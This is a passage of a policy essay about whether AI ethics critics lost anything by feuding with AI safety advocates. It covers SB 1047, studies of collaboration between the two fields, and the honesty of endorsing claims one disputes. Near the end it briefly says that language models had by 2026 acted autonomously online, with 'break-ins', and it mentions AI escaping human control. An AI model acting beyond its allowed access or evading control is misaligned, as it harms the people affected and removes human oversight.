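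Measures on the list have since gained support. California's SB 53 included incident reports, and the coalition letter of September 2026 asked for independent audits. The claim that the feud helped the lobbyists is harder to assess. Arnold and Toner cite no bill that failed because of it, and they concede that regulating AI over industry's objections "was always going to be a tall order". Their article also came late, appearing on 27 August 2024, in the week California's legislature passed SB 1047 and ten weeks before Trump's re-election.

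### What the studies of the divide measured

If the quarrel extended throughout both fields, a joint front would have been unrealistic. Two studies of research papers provide evidence on this, and their methods matter more than their headline findings.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One measured how directly the paper engaged with the other field, and the other how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Any score below 3 counted as low. A paper that engaged a lot and combined little was a confrontation, and a paper that scored high on both was a bridge. The great majority scored low on both. The rest divided unevenly:

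| Share of papers | Ethics | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject the other field's framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Place both sets of concerns side by side | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Treat a problem as belonging to both | 1.19% | 2.14% |

About 26 of the 32 hostile papers therefore came from ethics, which is a real asymmetry in a very small body of work.

The scores are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own if the reasons convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were. The papers also stop in July 2025, before the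 coalitions of 2026.

Their most useful finding for a joint front is that the two fields argue and cooperate over the same questions but don't engage with each other on much of the engineering. About a third of both the bridging and the hostile papers deal with human values, specifically how to teach them to an AI system and whose values to teach. No paper in either group deals with technical robustness, which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

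Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. That is less extreme than it sounds, because two equally large groups that chose co-authors at random would have about half of their collaborations inside their own group. Safety specialists collaborated within their field slightly more than ethics specialists did (73.5% of their collaborations against 68.2%). When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the overall figure rose to 90.7%, so the links between the two fields depend heavily on a few hundred people. Cardiologists and oncologists would probably show a similar pattern. Separate co-authorship is ordinary specialisation, and it can't show whether two groups would sign the same letter to a senator.

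*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) hints at what keeps researchers apart in practice. It surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research on human subjects. Technical researchers valued such research less and worked across disciplines less. Respondents' main obstacles were time, funding and access to participants, though unfamiliar methods also played a part. Most of the sample was recruited through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so it will have missed researchers who avoid the other field.

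### Whether the criticism had an effect

Ethics critics have strategic reason for regret only if three things are true: their criticism had an effect, stronger safety institutions would have protected their own agenda, and a joint front was possible. Someone who gave each an even chance and treated them as independent would put the probability of all three at one in eight. They are not independent, but the calculation is a useful check on an accusation that is easy to make.

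The best evidence for an effect is SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren's letter against the bill cited research by Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues, and Gavin Newsom's veto repeated one of her phrases. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan later used the word "distraction", as ethics critics had for years. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, he wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful", as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports.

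The critics also can't easily argue that words don't matter. The AI Now Institute holds that talk of extinction shifted governments' attention, and if one story about AI can do that, so can a rebuttal. A fair reply is that the extinction story had the backing of billionaires and a prime minister, while the rebuttal had the backing of a few small organisations.

The case that ethics critics had no reason for regret is stronger. Krishnan's remark came after the administration had repealed Biden's order and renamed the safety institute, and neither British nor American officials had relied on ethics critics when they changed the institutes. Even over SB 1047, eight Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom and summed up their worry as the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy", in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes. That worry gave legislators a reason to oppose the bill without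 a paper on open models. The criticism probably made a few opponents more comfortable in their opposition and changed no outcome that anyone has identified.

### Whether stronger safety institutions would have helped

The case for regret looks weakest on this premise. Its defenders can argue that oversight is easier to widen than to create. Once developers have to admit auditors and report incidents, a legislature can extend the rules to discrimination, and staff who know how to inspect a model are already in place. The EU's rules for the largest models, which also cover threats to fundamental rights, work a little like this.

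But Britain, the EU and California all kept or introduced safety measures while dropping, delaying or vetoing protections that ethics critics wanted. The safety side's greater strength did not help the ethics critics secure those protections in any of the three places.

SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophes, would have been an unlikely exception. A regulator whose remit is too narrow to help can also use up the money and political patience available for regulating AI, which is roughly what the AI Now Institute fears.

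Serena Oduro's experience at NIST counts against the possible objection that these institutions were narrow because ethics critics stayed outside while others designed them. She asked for change from the inside and didn't get it.

Obsolete observed that a setback for safety advocates would not give ethics critics the opening it gave accelerationists, and everything since has borne this out. Ethics critics gained nothing from the safety camp's defeats in 2025, so even if they lost little by the quarrel, they had no strategic reason to welcome those defeats.

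### Whether a joint front was possible

Ethics critics and people worried about existential risk had already taken the same side once, when both defended the EU's duties on large models while their quarrel was at its worst. Vice President Kamala Harris also addressed both concerns in a London speech during the Bletchley summit. She called existential threats "profound" and then discussed the people whom faulty and discriminatory AI had already hurt. The AI Now Institute recounts the speech with approval.

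The obstacles were different in the United States. Congress had no draft law comparable to the EU's, so the two camps had no single clause to defend together. Safety advocates would also have had to give up a narrow bill. Adding duties on discrimination to SB 1047 would have made it much bigger, with the California Chamber of Commerce opposing both the safety and the discrimination provisions, so its sponsors had good tactical reasons not to add them. The distrust was partly snobbery, but people who believe that a movement's donors profit from AI companies also have a reason to keep their distance, even when they like a particular bill.

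Still, the coalitions of 2026 overcame most of this. A similar front seems to have been possible in 2024 only in the sense that nothing prevented it, since few people on either side wanted it enough.

### Endorsing a claim one thinks false

Even if all three premises were true, ethics critics could still say that they owed the public their honest opinion, which was that extinction was a remote or meaningless danger. A scientist who signs a frightening statement for tactical reasons deceives the people who trust her and makes it harder for anyone to believe her when she warns about the next hiring tool. The belief also affects which policies people support. Someone who thinks AI may escape human control will want limits on building it, while someone who thinks it is unreliable software will want liability for selling it.

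This decisively answers the claim that critics should have joined the warnings. But critics had other honest options besides signing the extinction statement or calling it a ghost story. They could have kept quiet about it, or supported a bill while saying plainly that the danger it addressed was not the one they feared. Academics who signed the open letter for SB 1047 did the latter, as did some of the actors who thought catastrophic risk was nonsense.

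Honest critics also revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that language models would soon act on their own over the internet. By the autumn of 2026 they had done so, and a critic who still explains every warning as marketing has stopped testing her own view. She can revise that view without accepting Hubinger's 10%, for which the break-ins are weak evidence.

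If ethics critics regret anything, it is therefore most likely something fairly small, that they did not support SB 1047. The bill would have imposed binding rules on the companies they most distrusted, and the AI Now Institute later described its defeat as a turning point for regulation of every kind. Gebru, Bender or Whittaker had little to lose by supporting it and adding a sentence of disagreement, though Newsom would probably have vetoed it anyway.
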